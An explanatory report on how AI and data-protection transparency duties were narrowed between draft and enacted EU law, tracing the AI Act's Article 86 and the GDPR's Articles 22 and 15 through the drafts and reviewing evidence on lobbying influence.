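# How AI transparency obligations are weakened between proposal and enacted law

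## Transparency duties and the stages at which a law's text can change

Laws on artificial intelligence often contain transparency duties, which require disclosing information about an AI system to the people it affects, the public, business customers or a regulator. Legislators often write such a duty broadly in an early draft and enact a narrower one. In June 2023, for example, the European Parliament voted for a version of the EU's AI Act that let a person harmed by an AI-assisted decision ask for "the main parameters of the decision taken and the related input data", according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The enacted right, as given on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, covers the role of the AI system and "the main elements of the decision taken", but no longer includes the input data.

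A change to a transparency duty is a narrowing if the duty covers less, informs fewer people, takes effect later or carries a lighter penalty for violations than it did in a named earlier draft. The term describes only the direction of the change, not whether the earlier draft was good.

### Who receives the information

Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision a right to an explanation. "Explanation" can mean two different things, which *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, distinguishes using the example of credit scoring. Before anyone applies for a loan, a company can describe how its scoring system works in general, including the types of data it uses, its purpose and the likely effect of a low score. The company can tell a particular applicant which of her data counted, and how heavily, only after scoring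 her. A standard notice can satisfy a duty to describe the system in general, but a duty to explain individual decisions requires a separate answer for each person and costs more.

The other three audiences appear together in Article 53 of the AI Act, which applies to providers (developers) of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) sorts the article's duties by who receives the information. Regulators can demand technical documentation. Companies that build the model into their own products receive the information they need to do so lawfully. The public gets a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, the only thing the provider must publish on its own initiative. Sensitive detail goes to regulators and these companies, under confidentiality.

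Some scholars regard this arrangement as a reasonable compromise. Söderlund, in *High-risk AI transparency?*, describes the Act's powers for oversight bodies as "qualified transparency", a way to hold companies to account without exposing their secrets to competitors. However, outsiders must trust the regulator to read the documents and act on them. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2023), in *Reclaiming transparency*, observe that scholarship on AI often treats transparency as explaining a system's outputs. Anyone who followed only the right to explanation through the drafts would miss the changes to the duties owed to everybody else.

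### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amend it, and both must approve an identical text. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes how they reach agreement.

In Parliament, a committee drafts amendments under a rapporteur, the member who leads work on the proposal. The full Parliament can accept the committee's text as the basis for negotiation or amend it in a plenary vote. The result is the Parliament position. Committees have a lot of influence at this stage. Between 2019 and 2024 they adopted 187 negotiating mandates at first reading. Members challenged 20 of these in plenary, and all 20 challenges failed. Plenary votes produced another 93 mandates.

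Meanwhile, the member states' governments settle their own text in the Council, usually as a "general approach". In an inquiry that began in 2017, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, found that the Council did not systematically record each government's position in its preparatory bodies. Readers can often see that the Council softened a clause, but not who asked for the change.

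Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiate the final text in trilogues, closed meetings that the EU treaties do not mention but that have become routine. Parliament counted 973 of them in its 2019–2024 term. The negotiators work from a four-column document that shows the Commission's proposal, Parliament's text, the Council's text and the emerging compromise side by side. Staff settle much of the wording in technical meetings between the political ones, and Del Monte notes that the line between technical and political questions is not always clear. Once the negotiators have a deal, members of Parliament may still propose changes, but any change they adopt sends the text back to the Council. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the General Court noted that it was undisputed that Parliament and Council mostly adopt trilogue agreements without substantial amendment.

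The same case arose from a 2015 request by Emilio De Capitani, a Brussels resident, for Parliament's tables from several ongoing trilogues. For two tables on a law about Europol, the EU police agency, Parliament released the first three columns and withheld the fourth. It argued that disclosure would expose its negotiators to public pressure, and that a provisional compromise could mislead because "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". The General Court found no general presumption in favour of secrecy, but by then Parliament had already published both tables because the Europol negotiations were over.

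Readers can usually trace a change in wording afterwards, but they may not be able to find the reason for it. If negotiators give up a disclosure duty in return for something elsewhere in the law, the fourth column shows the resulting text but not the trade.

Readers can still use the first three columns alone to trace each change to an institution and a date. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Annex to Opinion 3/2015* (2015) sets out the three institutions' versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, with additions in bold italics and deletions struck through. One clause concerns companies outside the EU that monitor people inside it. The Commission wrote "the monitoring of their behaviour". Parliament widened this to the monitoring of the people themselves, and the Council narrowed it to behaviour that takes place within the EU.

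What a duty requires in practice can still change after a law is adopted. The Commission issues guidelines and templates, and outside experts draft codes of practice at its request. For example, the law requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training data, which gives providers little guidance on what to write. The template that the Commission published in 2025 sets the format. Margoni and King argue that this template leaves providers so many choices that rights holders can check little with it. If they are right, the duty narrowed in practice although its article did not change. Parliament and Council can also amend a law after it is enacted.

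### How a US state makes a law

The procedure in American states involves fewer institutions, but the governor can veto a bill. A legislator introduces the bill in one chamber, committees hold hearings and amend it, and the full chamber votes. In every state except Nebraska, which has only one chamber, the second chamber then does the same, and the two must agree on one version before it goes to the governor.

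After a bill passes the legislature, the governor can sign or veto it. In most states, overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority, so a governor can often get a bill amended before it arrives by hinting at a veto. In New York, the governor can also sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments. State agencies may later write regulations that fill in the details.

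State legislatures publish successive versions of a bill, so changes are easier to date than those made in a trilogue. Conversations between the sponsor, the governor's office and lobbyists leave no comparable record.

### The legal weight of a recital

An EU regulation opens with a preamble of numbered recitals, followed by operative articles. The articles create binding rights and duties. The recitals give the reasons for the law and are "not themselves substantive provisions of law", according to the official notes to the United Kingdom's *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018*.

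The standard authority on the legal force of recitals is the Court of Justice's *Casa Fleischhandels-GmbH v Bundesanstalt für landwirtschaftliche Marktordnung* (1989), Case 215/88. A German meat trader had received public aid for storing beef. The general rule allowed at most six days between slaughter and storage. Several earlier aid schemes, since expired, had extended this to ten days. The scheme governing two of the trader's contracts had no such extension in its articles, but its German version included a recital, worded like those in the earlier schemes, about the need to adapt the time limit. The Court held that a recital "may cast light on the interpretation to be given to a legal rule" but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule", so the six-day limit applied.

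The recital was missing from every other language version, which gave the Court a second ground for ignoring it and made the case easy to decide. But the judges stated the general rule first, without conditions, and lawyers have cited it that way since.

Wachter and colleagues explain that a court can use a recital to choose between possible meanings of an ambiguous article, but that a recital adds no disclosure duty when the article is clear. A regulator would also find it hard to justify fining a company for ignoring a duty that no article contains, since fair procedure requires the law to set out punishable duties beforehand. Wachter and colleagues do cite one scholar, Ugo Pagallo, who holds that recitals can alter the binding rules. They also cite a 1997 judgment in which the Court of Justice treated an act's operative part as inseparable from its stated reasons when a judge has to interpret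 it. Moving a duty into a recital therefore removes its binding force but leaves words that a court may later use to interpret the law. The GDPR's right to an explanation was moved into recital 71 in this way.

### Ways to narrow a duty

A recital is one of several places to which a transparency duty can be moved. Suppose a first draft reads: "From 2027, a lender that uses AI to decide on loans shall publish the data its system relies on, or pay a fine of up to 4% of turnover." Legislators who want a weaker duty can change this text in at least eight ways.

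| Change | The sentence afterwards | What goes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | None | The whole duty |
| Move to a recital | "Lenders that use AI to decide on loans *should* publish the data their systems rely on." | Binding force and the fine |
| Narrower scope | "From 2027, a lender that uses AI to decide on loans *without human involvement* shall publish…" | Every lender that keeps a person in the process |
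| Added qualifier | "…shall publish, *as far as is technically feasible*, the data its system relies on…" | Certainty about what the lender owes |
| Trade-secret exception | "…the data its system relies on, *except trade secrets*…" | Whatever counts as a secret |
| Regulator in place of the public | "…shall *give the regulator, on request,* the data its system relies on…" | Borrowers, journalists and researchers as readers |
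| Delay | "From *2030*, a lender that uses AI…" | Three years of disclosure |
| Lower penalty | "…or pay a fine of up to *€10,000*." | Much of a large lender's reason to comply |

Drafters can combine these changes, and can delete part of a duty as well as all of it. The AI Act's drafters removed the part about input data and also narrowed the scope. Parliament's 2023 text had also covered harm to a person's "socio-economic well-being", while Article 86 covers harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

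Qualifiers and exceptions are much harder to measure than a three-year delay, because their size depends on who applies them. The sentence in the table would be the same whoever decides what is a trade secret. If the lender alone decides, the exception may cancel the duty. Margoni and King favour a procedure in which the company must substantiate its claim, a public authority decides, and the authority's reasons can be reviewed.

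When a law sends information to a regulator instead of the public, fewer people can read it, but it may be more detailed. The regulator may obtain technical files that no legislature would have ordered a company to publish. Any comparison should therefore record the two changes separately.

### The choice of baseline

Whether a duty was weakened depends on which earlier draft it is compared with. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no article on a right to explanation, so the Commission's column beside Parliament's version is blank in the EUR-Lex text. Article 86 is therefore a new right compared with the proposal, but a reduced version of the right in Parliament's 2023 text.

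Parliament's version of the EU AI Act is not a reliable baseline for measuring how the law was weakened, because Parliament itself lowered one of the penalties the Commission had proposed. The Commission proposed fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover for AI systems that broke the Act's rules on data quality and governance. Parliament's amendments reduced that maximum to €20 million or 4%, though they raised the maximum for prohibited uses of AI to €40 million or 7%.

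Negotiators who expect to compromise have reason to ask for more than they would settle for, so part of the gap between the European Parliament's position and the final law may consist of demands that Parliament never expected to win. American bills raise the same problem, since a sponsor can introduce an ambitious text expecting to trim it in committee. Where the Commission, Parliament and Council texts are all available, comparing the law with each of them is fairer than comparing it with only one.

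### Capture or correction

There are two competing explanations for why some duties are still narrower after a fair comparison. The first is capture, meaning that companies with money and access persuaded legislators to protect them from scrutiny. In *Gutting AI transparency in the name of deregulation will not help Europe*, the campaign group Open Future lists AI developers' objections to disclosing training data (trade secrecy, security and the burden of compliance), but argues that they more likely want to avoid legal liability and keep an advantage over competitors. *Blind transparency*, a critical academic study of the AI Act's language, finds that the Act puts the interests of industry ahead of citizens' rights.

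The other explanation is that early drafts sometimes require the impossible, and later stages correct them. *Transparency in the Labyrinths of the EU AI Act* (2025) starts from the premise that complete transparency in AI is impossible. Wachter and colleagues, who do not usually side with industry, also accept that complex statistical methods can limit a company's ability to explain a particular decision.

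Both explanations can be true of one clause, because a lobbyist may press an objection that happens to be sound. If capture explains a change, the final wording should resemble what companies asked for, and cheap, feasible duties should disappear along with the difficult ones. If correction explains it, people with nothing to gain should have raised the same objections, and the revised duty should still give its audience information it can act on.

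The omission of input data from Article 86 illustrates how hard it can be to tell why a provision was cut. Technical impossibility is a poor explanation, because a lender usually holds the data it fed into a scoring system. But a drafter could have cut the phrase as a duplicate, since the GDPR already gives people a right of access to their personal data. Only evidence from outside the two texts, such as lobbying papers or negotiators' recollections, could establish whether that was the reason.

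## The GDPR, 2012 to 2016: explanation moves from an article to a recital

The GDPR contains two protections for people who face automated decisions. Article 22 limits decisions that a computer makes alone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 15 lets a person ask an organisation what it does with her data and, in some cases, how its automated decisions work. Both come from the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced.

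The Commission proposed the new regulation on 25 January 2012. Parliament adopted its position on 12 March 2014, the governments agreed their general approach on 15 June 2015, and the final text dates from 27 April 2016. Parliament's version put a right to an explanation in the article on automated decisions, but the final text moved it to recital 71, which guides interpretation and is not binding. A 2015 table by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's independent adviser on privacy law, shows the three drafts alongside the wording the Supervisor recommended to the negotiators. The civil liberties group Statewatch hosts the table.

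### The article on automated decisions

Article 20 of the drafts covered automated decisions. The Commission gave everyone a right "not to be subject to a measure" that had legal effects on them or significantly affected them, if it was based "solely on automated processing" meant to evaluate them, for example by predicting their performance at work. It made exceptions for contracts, measures authorised by law, and consent. The only safeguard it named for contract cases was "the right to obtain human intervention". It did not mention explanation, although it reserved a power to specify further safeguards later.

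Parliament's version covered profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person or predict her behaviour. Profiling with legal or similarly significant effects could not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. It had to include human assessment, and the required safeguards included "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

The word "predominantly" matters whenever an employee signs off on what the software recommends. If a bank clerk confirms each of the software's refusals with a click, the bank can argue that its decisions are not "solely" automated, but it would have more trouble denying that they are "predominantly" automated.

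The Council restored the word "solely". Its article required organisations to offer "at least" human intervention, a chance to state one's point of view and a chance to contest the decision, but it mentioned explanation only in recital 58. The Council of the European Union's trilogue table of 16 November 2015 shows that Parliament had included an explanation in its article but not in its recital 58.

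| Text | Degree of automation | Safeguards in the article | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2012 | "solely" | Human intervention, as an example | None |
| Parliament, 2014 | "solely or predominantly" | Human assessment, explanation | In the article |
| Council, 2015 | "solely" | Human intervention, stating a view, contesting the decision | In the recital |
| Supervisor, 2015 | "solely or predominantly" | Human assessment, stating a view, contesting the decision | Not in the article |
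| Enacted law, 2016 | "solely" | Human intervention, stating a view, contesting the decision | In the recital |

The enacted Article 22(3) uses the Council's list of safeguards word for word. Recital 71 is also close to the Council's version, with "get an explanation" changed to "obtain an explanation" and "contest" to "challenge". The negotiators restored one line from the Commission's recital that Parliament had kept and the Council had deleted, which said that such measures should not concern a child. They left explanation in the recital, where the Council had put it.

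The Council's list was also narrower than Parliament's because it applied only to decisions based on a contract or on consent. If a national or EU law authorised the automated decision, that law had to provide its own "suitable measures", which the article did not specify. Parliament's safeguards had covered those decisions as well, but the enacted article kept the Council's limit.

### Where Parliament's version was weaker

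Parliament weakened the article in one respect by replacing the right not to be subject to certain measures with a right "to object" to profiling. An organisation may carry on until somebody objects, which puts the burden on people who may not know they are being profiled. Parliament tried to address this by requiring organisations to tell people of the right "in a highly visible manner". Its right also covered every kind of profiling, not only fully automated measures with serious effects. The enacted text, Article 22, returned to the Commission's formula, but Wachter and colleagues point out that it can be read either as a ban or as a right to object.

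Parliament may have narrowed the final law by adding the word "similarly". The Commission's article covered measures that "significantly" affect a person. Parliament changed this to "similarly significantly", so that the effect must be comparable to a legal one. In the Council, the Czech government asked for the same word, and the Commission replied that adding it would lower data protection standards. The enacted Article 22(1) includes "similarly".

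Parliament also added a recital on pseudonymous data, meaning data that identify a person only in combination with other information. Under it, profiling based solely on such data "should be presumed not to significantly affect" anyone. An advertiser or data broker using pseudonymous data could have cited that presumption to avoid the stricter rules. The Council's text did not include the presumption.

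The right to contest a decision came from the Council. Parliament's list of safeguards included neither that right nor the right to express one's point of view. According to Wachter and colleagues, the 1995 Directive mentioned only one safeguard, the chance to express one's views. Compared with the Directive, the enacted article therefore added human intervention and the right to contest. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a book chapter that compares the two laws, also finds the protection in Article 22 stronger on its face but raises doubts about it.

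The Supervisor's recommendation is perhaps the strongest evidence that commercial pressure alone does not account for the removal of explanation from the article. The Supervisor had no trade secrets to protect and took Parliament's side on "predominantly" and on human assessment, yet the recommended Article 20 contained no right to an explanation. The Supervisor may have thought the right of access sufficient, because the recommended Article 15 required "meaningful information about the logic involved in any automated data processing", but this is a guess from the two texts. Even so, the recommendation shows that somebody could leave explanation out of the article without wanting to withhold information from people.

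### How the words reached the recital

The Council's working party on data protection took up profiling in the first half of 2014. In April the Article 29 Working Party (2014), which brought together the national data protection authorities, sent a reminder of the advice on profiling it had adopted in May 2013, because the subject was on the Council's agenda. By 30 June, recital 58 of a draft from the Council of the European Union (2014) included a right "to get an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The footnote to those words reads "Further to PL suggestion", which means Poland had proposed them. The Council's revised draft of 19 December 2014 has the same phrase and footnote.

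The Council was amending the Commission's proposal, whose recital did not mention explanation. Poland suggested adding it, and the Council did. From the Council's side, this expanded the text. It was a narrowing only in comparison with Parliament's article.

Even so, the Polish phrase almost certainly came from Parliament. Parliament's article required "human assessment" and an explanation of the decision reached after "such assessment". The Council's recital has "human intervention" instead, so "such assessment" no longer clearly refers to anything before it. The unclear reference is still in recital 71.

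It also raises a question about what Parliament had voted for. Suppose a lender's software refuses a loan, the applicant asks for a human assessment, and an employee reviews the file and confirms the refusal. Read literally, Parliament's article would have entitled the applicant to an explanation of the decision reached after this review. The employee might say that the applicant's income was too low for the sum requested, without describing how the software had weighed it. If she had simply relied on the software's score, an honest explanation would have to mention it, but the duty would still be to explain her decision, not the algorithm.

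Recital 71 can be read more broadly, because it begins with decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, and "such assessment" could refer to that automated evaluation. Wachter and colleagues read the recital as describing an explanation of a specific automated decision after it has been made, and they treat Parliament's article as the binding version of the same right. Read literally, Parliament's words suggest that it may have wanted a narrower right than the "right to explanation" that people later discussed.

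### Access to the logic of automated decisions

Article 15 has a different history, because the Commission made the largest cut and the later stages restored most of what it had removed. Under the 1995 Directive, a person could obtain "knowledge of the logic involved in any automatic processing" of their data, "at least in the case of" the automated decisions that the Directive restricted. The Commission's 2012 article left out the logic and covered only "the significance and envisaged consequences" of the processing, again "at least" for the measures in Article 20. The Commission kept a reference to "the logic of the data" in recital 51, so it had already moved one transparency duty from an article to a recital before the other institutions began work.

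Parliament put the reference to the logic back into the article and broadened it, giving people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved in any automated processing". This would have covered a shop's recommendation system or a newspaper's advertising software as well as a bank's credit scoring. The Council also restored the reference, but only "in the case of decisions based on automated processing" under Article 20, and it left out the word "meaningful".

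The enacted Article 15(1)(h) combines Parliament's phrase "meaningful information" with the Council's link to the article on automated decisions. It entitles a person to learn whether automated decision-making under Article 22 exists and, "at least in those cases, meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. The words "at least in those cases" bring back the structure of the 1995 Directive. They set a minimum but leave it unclear whether an organisation owes anything to people whose cases fall outside Article 22, such as applicants whose automated result a clerk confirms with a click.

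The enacted duty is weaker than Parliament's version, stronger than the Commission's and close to the one Europeans already had under the Directive. It goes further than the Directive in one respect, because the same words also appear in Articles 13 and 14, which require organisations to inform people without waiting for a request. Under the Directive, only people who asked were entitled to information about the logic.

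Wachter and colleagues doubt that Article 15 gives anyone an explanation of an individual decision. An organisation must send the notices under Articles 13 and 14 around the time it collects the data, before it has decided anything, so the notices can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 repeats the wording of those articles, and "envisaged consequences" refers to decisions not yet made. If Wachter and colleagues are right, Article 15 does not supply the explanation that Article 22 lacks. Parliament's version of Article 15 would have had the same weakness, since it also required information about "the logic involved" without mentioning particular decisions.

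The negotiators also moved a protection for companies from an article into a recital. The Council's Article 15 had denied people a copy of their data if making it would disclose "confidential data of the controller", the organisation responsible for the processing, or infringe intellectual property rights. The enacted article replaced this express exception with the condition that the right to a copy must not adversely affect "the rights and freedoms of others". Companies can still invoke trade secrets and intellectual property, which appear in recital 63 with a warning that they should not lead to a refusal of all information.

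### The reasons governments gave

The Council of the European Union usually does not disclose who asked for what, but its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) records objections country by country in more than 200 footnotes. In this paper, dated 27 April, the presidency, the government chairing the Council's meetings, asked the other governments to endorse the chapter on individual rights.

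Several governments argued for limiting access to the logic. Poland and Romania had reservations about the word "logic" because "the underlying algorithm should not be disclosed". Sweden wanted to delete the word. Belgium and Italy opposed deletion because the new law would then protect people less than the 1995 Directive. Germany, with Dutch support, proposed that the right should not apply where the information would disclose trade secrets. On the parallel duty to inform people in advance, Denmark asked for deletion because it found the requirement too burdensome. Ireland and Sweden thought it unnecessary to mention the logic there because Article 15 already did.

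Neither camp got everything it wanted. The reference to logic stayed, and Germany's trade-secret exception did not become part of Article 15(1)(h). Governments made real arguments to one another about secrecy and cost, though the footnotes cannot show whether companies had supplied them. Some governments supported disclosure in some respects and opposed it in others. Germany wanted the trade-secret exception but also wanted member states to be free to extend people's rights, and gave as its example German credit-scoring rules that provided more information than the draft regulation. Poland objected to disclosing algorithms but had asked for explanations of decisions, presumably because it saw these as two different things, as many scholars do.

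The same paper records governments' positions on the scope of Article 20 itself. Nine governments had scrutiny reservations, meaning that they were still examining the text. Poland unsuccessfully proposed replacing "solely" with "predominantly", as Parliament had done. It also wanted the list of safeguards to cover every exception, not only contract and consent, a limit Ireland had suggested. Germany and Spain said that some automated decisions protect people, for instance by excluding children from certain advertising. The Netherlands said that profiling was more a matter of transparency for the person concerned. The presidency reported that its text reflected the views of most delegations.

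No footnote to Article 20 or recital 58 gives a reason for keeping explanation out of the article, and there is no record of anyone proposing to move it there or objecting. The objections about algorithms and trade secrets concern Article 15. They may also have influenced the drafting of Article 20, but the paper does not make that connection.

### The inference that the omission was deliberate

Wachter and colleagues argue that the omission of explanation from Article 22 is unlikely to be an oversight. They infer that legislators deliberately put the right in recital 71 so that it would not be binding. The safeguards in the two texts are almost identical, and explanation is the main difference between them. Parliament had proposed including it in the article, but the trilogue did not adopt it there.

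The Council papers also suggest that leaving explanation out of the article was not an oversight. By June 2014 explanation was in the recital but not in the article, and this was still the case in the general approach a year later, even though officials had revised both passages in the meantime. The negotiators also had Parliament's article in front of them when the trilogues began, so it is very unlikely that so many readers all missed a mistake.

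The governments' intentions are harder to establish. Wachter and colleagues quote a 2014 Council draft in which the article's list of safeguards began with "such as". Human intervention and the other safeguards were therefore only examples of suitable measures. Adding explanation as another example in a recital would have seemed natural, and it would have mattered little which list an example was in. By April 2015, "at least" had replaced "such as" in the article. A footnote attributes the change to Belgium, with French support. The change was meant to strengthen the article, and it did, by making the listed safeguards compulsory. But it also made the difference between the two lists matter legally, because explanation was only in the recital and so fell outside the compulsory minimum. The footnotes contain no sign that any government noticed or wanted this effect.

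The drafts fit at least two accounts of this history. In one, the governments read Parliament's article, decided that a binding duty to explain went too far, and offered a recital as a concession. In the other, they accepted Poland's addition as a useful illustration of an open-ended article, and the addition's legal status changed when they tightened the list around it. The first account is more plausible for the final stage, when the Council's version prevailed over Parliament's, while the second may better describe 2014.

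"Legislators" is also too broad a term for the people whose intentions are in question. Parliament had voted for a binding requirement to explain, so if anyone preferred to omit it, it was the Council. Parliament's negotiators accepted the omission but may not have wanted it. They may have given up the requirement in exchange for something they valued more, or believed that "suitable measures" in the article, read with the recital, would be enough. Wachter and colleagues accept that a court could one day interpret "suitable measures" to include an explanation.

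The four-column table of November 2015 is the document most likely to show when Parliament gave way. The Council released it to the public on 27 November, during the negotiations. The proposal and the two institutions' positions are complete, but the Council deleted every entry in the column headed "Tentative agreement in trilogue".

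## Evidence from the GDPR years on lobbying and closed negotiations

Without the compromise column, outsiders cannot see when or why Parliament's negotiators gave up a binding right to an explanation. Researchers have instead looked for evidence of influence on the GDPR in lobby papers, amendments, spending and meeting records, interviews and successive drafts. Identical wording in a lobby paper and an amendment shows where the wording came from, but not whether the lobbying changed anyone's mind. Spending and meeting records show who had the money and access to persuade. Comparing drafts shows whose text became law. Researchers depend on the people involved to explain their motives, which they may have forgotten or may prefer to describe in a flattering way.

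### Copied amendments

In early 2013 several of Parliament's committees were working on the Commission's proposal. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, noticed that some amendments closely resembled papers from Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and the European Banking Federation, according to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*. He and the German group OpenDataCity launched LobbyPlag, a website that compared leaked lobby papers with members' amendments word by word.

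The Daily Dot reported that LobbyPlag had found 64 instances of identical text. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data* reported that 19 members had proposed text copied from industry. Open Rights Group's *LobbyPlag brief* reported "lobby content" in the amendments of three British Conservatives: 25.45% of Malcolm Harbour's, 23.64% of Sajjad Karim's and 22.73% of Giles Chichester's.

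Privacy International described these percentages as the share of each member's content that was copied, but they are almost certainly shares of amendments. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes 14 industry amendments to Harbour and 10 to Chichester, and 14 out of 55 is 25.45%, while 10 out of 44 is 22.73%. About a quarter of Harbour's amendments therefore contained some lobby wording, which is a weaker finding than that a quarter of his text was copied.

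One copied passage concerned profiling. The American Chamber of Commerce wanted to replace the Commission's restriction on fully automated measures with a rule against decisions that are "unfair or discriminatory". Harbour, Karim and Chichester each proposed the Chamber's text in a different committee, and the internal market committee then adopted it in its opinion, as the digital rights network EDRi reported in *Lobby groups take CTRL+V of data protection proposal* (2013). EDRi pointed out that the new rule would cover only measures that were probably illegal already.

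The internal market committee had only an advisory role, because the civil liberties committee led the work. Neither Parliament's position of March 2014 nor the enacted Article 22 used the Chamber's text.

None of the matches that Open Rights Group and EDRi listed concerned a right to an explanation. The Commission proposal that the committees were amending contained no such right, so there was none to delete. But the Chamber's wording would have replaced the article to which Parliament added its provision on explanations.

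### Reasons for copying

MEPs also copied from campaigners. Hildén (2019), in *The Politics of Datafication*, a doctoral dissertation on lobbying over the GDPR, found that Green and Pirate members had borrowed extensively from EDRi and the Dutch group Bits of Freedom. One of them, Eva Lichtenberger, was a prominent critic of corporate influence on the amendments. In Hastings (2013), *Lobbyists' demands were 'copied into law by MEPs'*, she defended treating the two kinds of copying differently on the grounds that industry had sent hundreds of submissions and NGOs far fewer. Horten (2013), in *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, asked whether copying was bad only when the text came from a large corporation. She argued that a list of matching passages could reveal a problem, but that only someone who knew the politics could say what an amendment was for.

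A member may also copy a text because she already agrees with it. Harbour told Hastings that he had consulted widely and tabled the amendments he thought would best improve the draft. One detail in Open Rights Group's comparison supports him. He and a colleague took the Chamber's definition of pseudonymous data and added their own clause, which eased the burden on companies further. Since they went beyond what the Chamber had requested, they probably did not need much persuading.

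Party differences also fit the explanation that members chose the lobby papers that suited their politics. LobbyPlag's volunteers, who were privacy activists, rated more than 3,100 amendments by their effect on privacy and judged 1,263 to weaken it, 943 to strengthen it and 953 to be neutral. According to Hildén, the left and the Greens mostly proposed stronger rules, while the centre-right, liberals and conservatives mostly proposed weaker ones.

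In other cases the member seems to have had no view on the amendments. Marco Maas of LobbyPlag told Hastings that one German member did not know where the wording of his amendment came from. In November 2013 EUobserver reported on Louis Michel, a Belgian liberal with 229 amendments in his name, 158 of which weakened the regulation. Michel was said to have been unaware of them and blamed his assistant, who reportedly resigned. If that account is right, lobbyists could get amendments submitted by sending text to a busy office, without persuading the legislator.

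Members of the European Parliament proposed more than 5,300 amendments to the GDPR. Most proposed amendments fail, whoever wrote them, so Hildén checked how much lobby wording reached the text that Parliament adopted. He collected Parliament's additions in one document and used plagiarism software to compare it with the leaked lobby papers, looking for shared phrases of at least six words. The largest overlap, 16%, was with EDRi's paper. The American Chamber of Commerce's paper overlapped by 12%, but when Hildén read the matching passages, only one was close enough to count as copying.

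Hildén himself gives the percentages little weight because lobby papers often reprint the Commission's text, which produces false matches. The test also excluded everything Parliament deleted, which is a serious gap because companies often wanted a clause removed and didn't need to supply new wording.

### Automated matching on a larger scale

LobbyPlag could find copied sentences but not ideas borrowed in different words. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, tried to detect both across the 2014–2019 term. They gathered 48,970 position papers from 2,558 interest groups and compared them with members' speeches and about 89,000 amendments. A language model summarised each paper and, for each amendment, wrote a sentence that a lobbyist seeking the change might have put in a position paper. A second program scored how close the texts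 were in meaning.

Texts can be close in meaning and still contradict each other. One speech supported the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, and one lobby paper opposed it, yet the pair scored 0.904 for similarity, where 1 means identical. For speeches, the researchers therefore added a step that filters out contradictory pairs.

No list of proven cases of influence exists, so Suresh and colleagues tested their scores against retweets between members and lobby groups, and against meetings that members declared after 2019, when Parliament began to require this of rapporteurs and others in key positions. When a member and lobby group that had met were compared with a pair that had not, the scores based on amendments ranked the first pair higher 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

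A much cruder method did almost as well. Multiplying the number of a member's amendments by the number of a group's position papers, without reading any of them, gave 72%, since active members meet active lobby groups. The content of the texts added only about five percentage points. It added more when the researchers compared speeches with retweets, raising accuracy from 65% to 76%.

Suresh and colleagues call a match a convergence of views and do not claim to have measured influence. Convergence would appear even if lobbying changed nothing, because lobbyists tend to avoid legislators they know to be hostile. The data also begin too late to cover the GDPR amendments of 2013, for which LobbyPlag's smaller collection remains more useful.

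### Money and coalitions

Businesses had more lobbying resources in total than NGOs. Ruohonen (2019), in *David and Goliath*, compared organisations in the EU's lobbying register that declared an interest in privacy. The average business group did not have much more money or staff than the average NGO, but the register listed 616 companies and business associations and only 166 NGOs. Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft together had a lobbying budget only slightly smaller than that of these NGOs combined. The 2019 figures cover all of an organisation's EU lobbying, so they measure its general capacity rather than its spending on the GDPR.

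Lobbyists with more resources did not always get what they wanted. Business dominated the Commission's consultations of 2009 and 2011, which drew 455 replies, but Hildén found the Commission's proposal closer to what privacy advocates wanted. He attributes this largely to the Commission's justice department, which was in charge of the proposal and worked closely with the data protection authorities.

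Business was also divided. Atikcan and Chalmers (2018), in *Choosing lobbying sides*, found that finance and retail firms faced particular costs and had reason to lobby against the GDPR, but that a large and varied group of firms on the other side had more lobbying power. Finance was one of the industries with most to lose from a right to explanation, because lenders would have had to explain many automated decisions, and it was on the weaker side. But firms that supported the GDPR as a whole could still have opposed that right.

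The political climate changed in June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. *Regulating the European data-driven economy* (Laurer and Seidl, 2021) asks why the EU strengthened data protection despite intensive lobbying by powerful businesses. According to Hildén, who drew on an earlier version of their work, Laurer and Seidl mapped the public arguments of 103 actors and found that the GDPR's supporters were the smaller and less connected camp before the revelations but the stronger one afterwards. Parliament voted on its position nine months after the revelations, so this shift may help explain why so little of the copied text survived. However, the civil liberties committee's rapporteur, the Green member Jan Philipp Albrecht, was a privacy activist and might have resisted much of it anyway.

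### Whose wording became law

Hildén compared all the drafts with the final regulation and concluded that when Parliament and the Council proposed different changes to a provision, the Council's version usually prevailed. He also traced several ideas from their early supporters through the drafts. The table lists six of these ideas.

| Idea | Early supporters | Commission | Parliament | Council | Enacted GDPR |
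|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some duties apply only to high-risk processing | American Chamber of Commerce, European Privacy Officers Forum | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Unambiguous" consent instead of explicit consent | Microsoft, American Chamber of Commerce | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate category for pseudonymous data | American Chamber of Commerce, Business Software Alliance, Yahoo | No | Yes | No | No |
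| "Reasonable expectations" test for reusing data | Microsoft | No | Yes | No | Recital only |
| Employees' say over workplace data | Trade unions | No | Yes | No | No |
| Privacy by default | Data protection authorities, consumer groups | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

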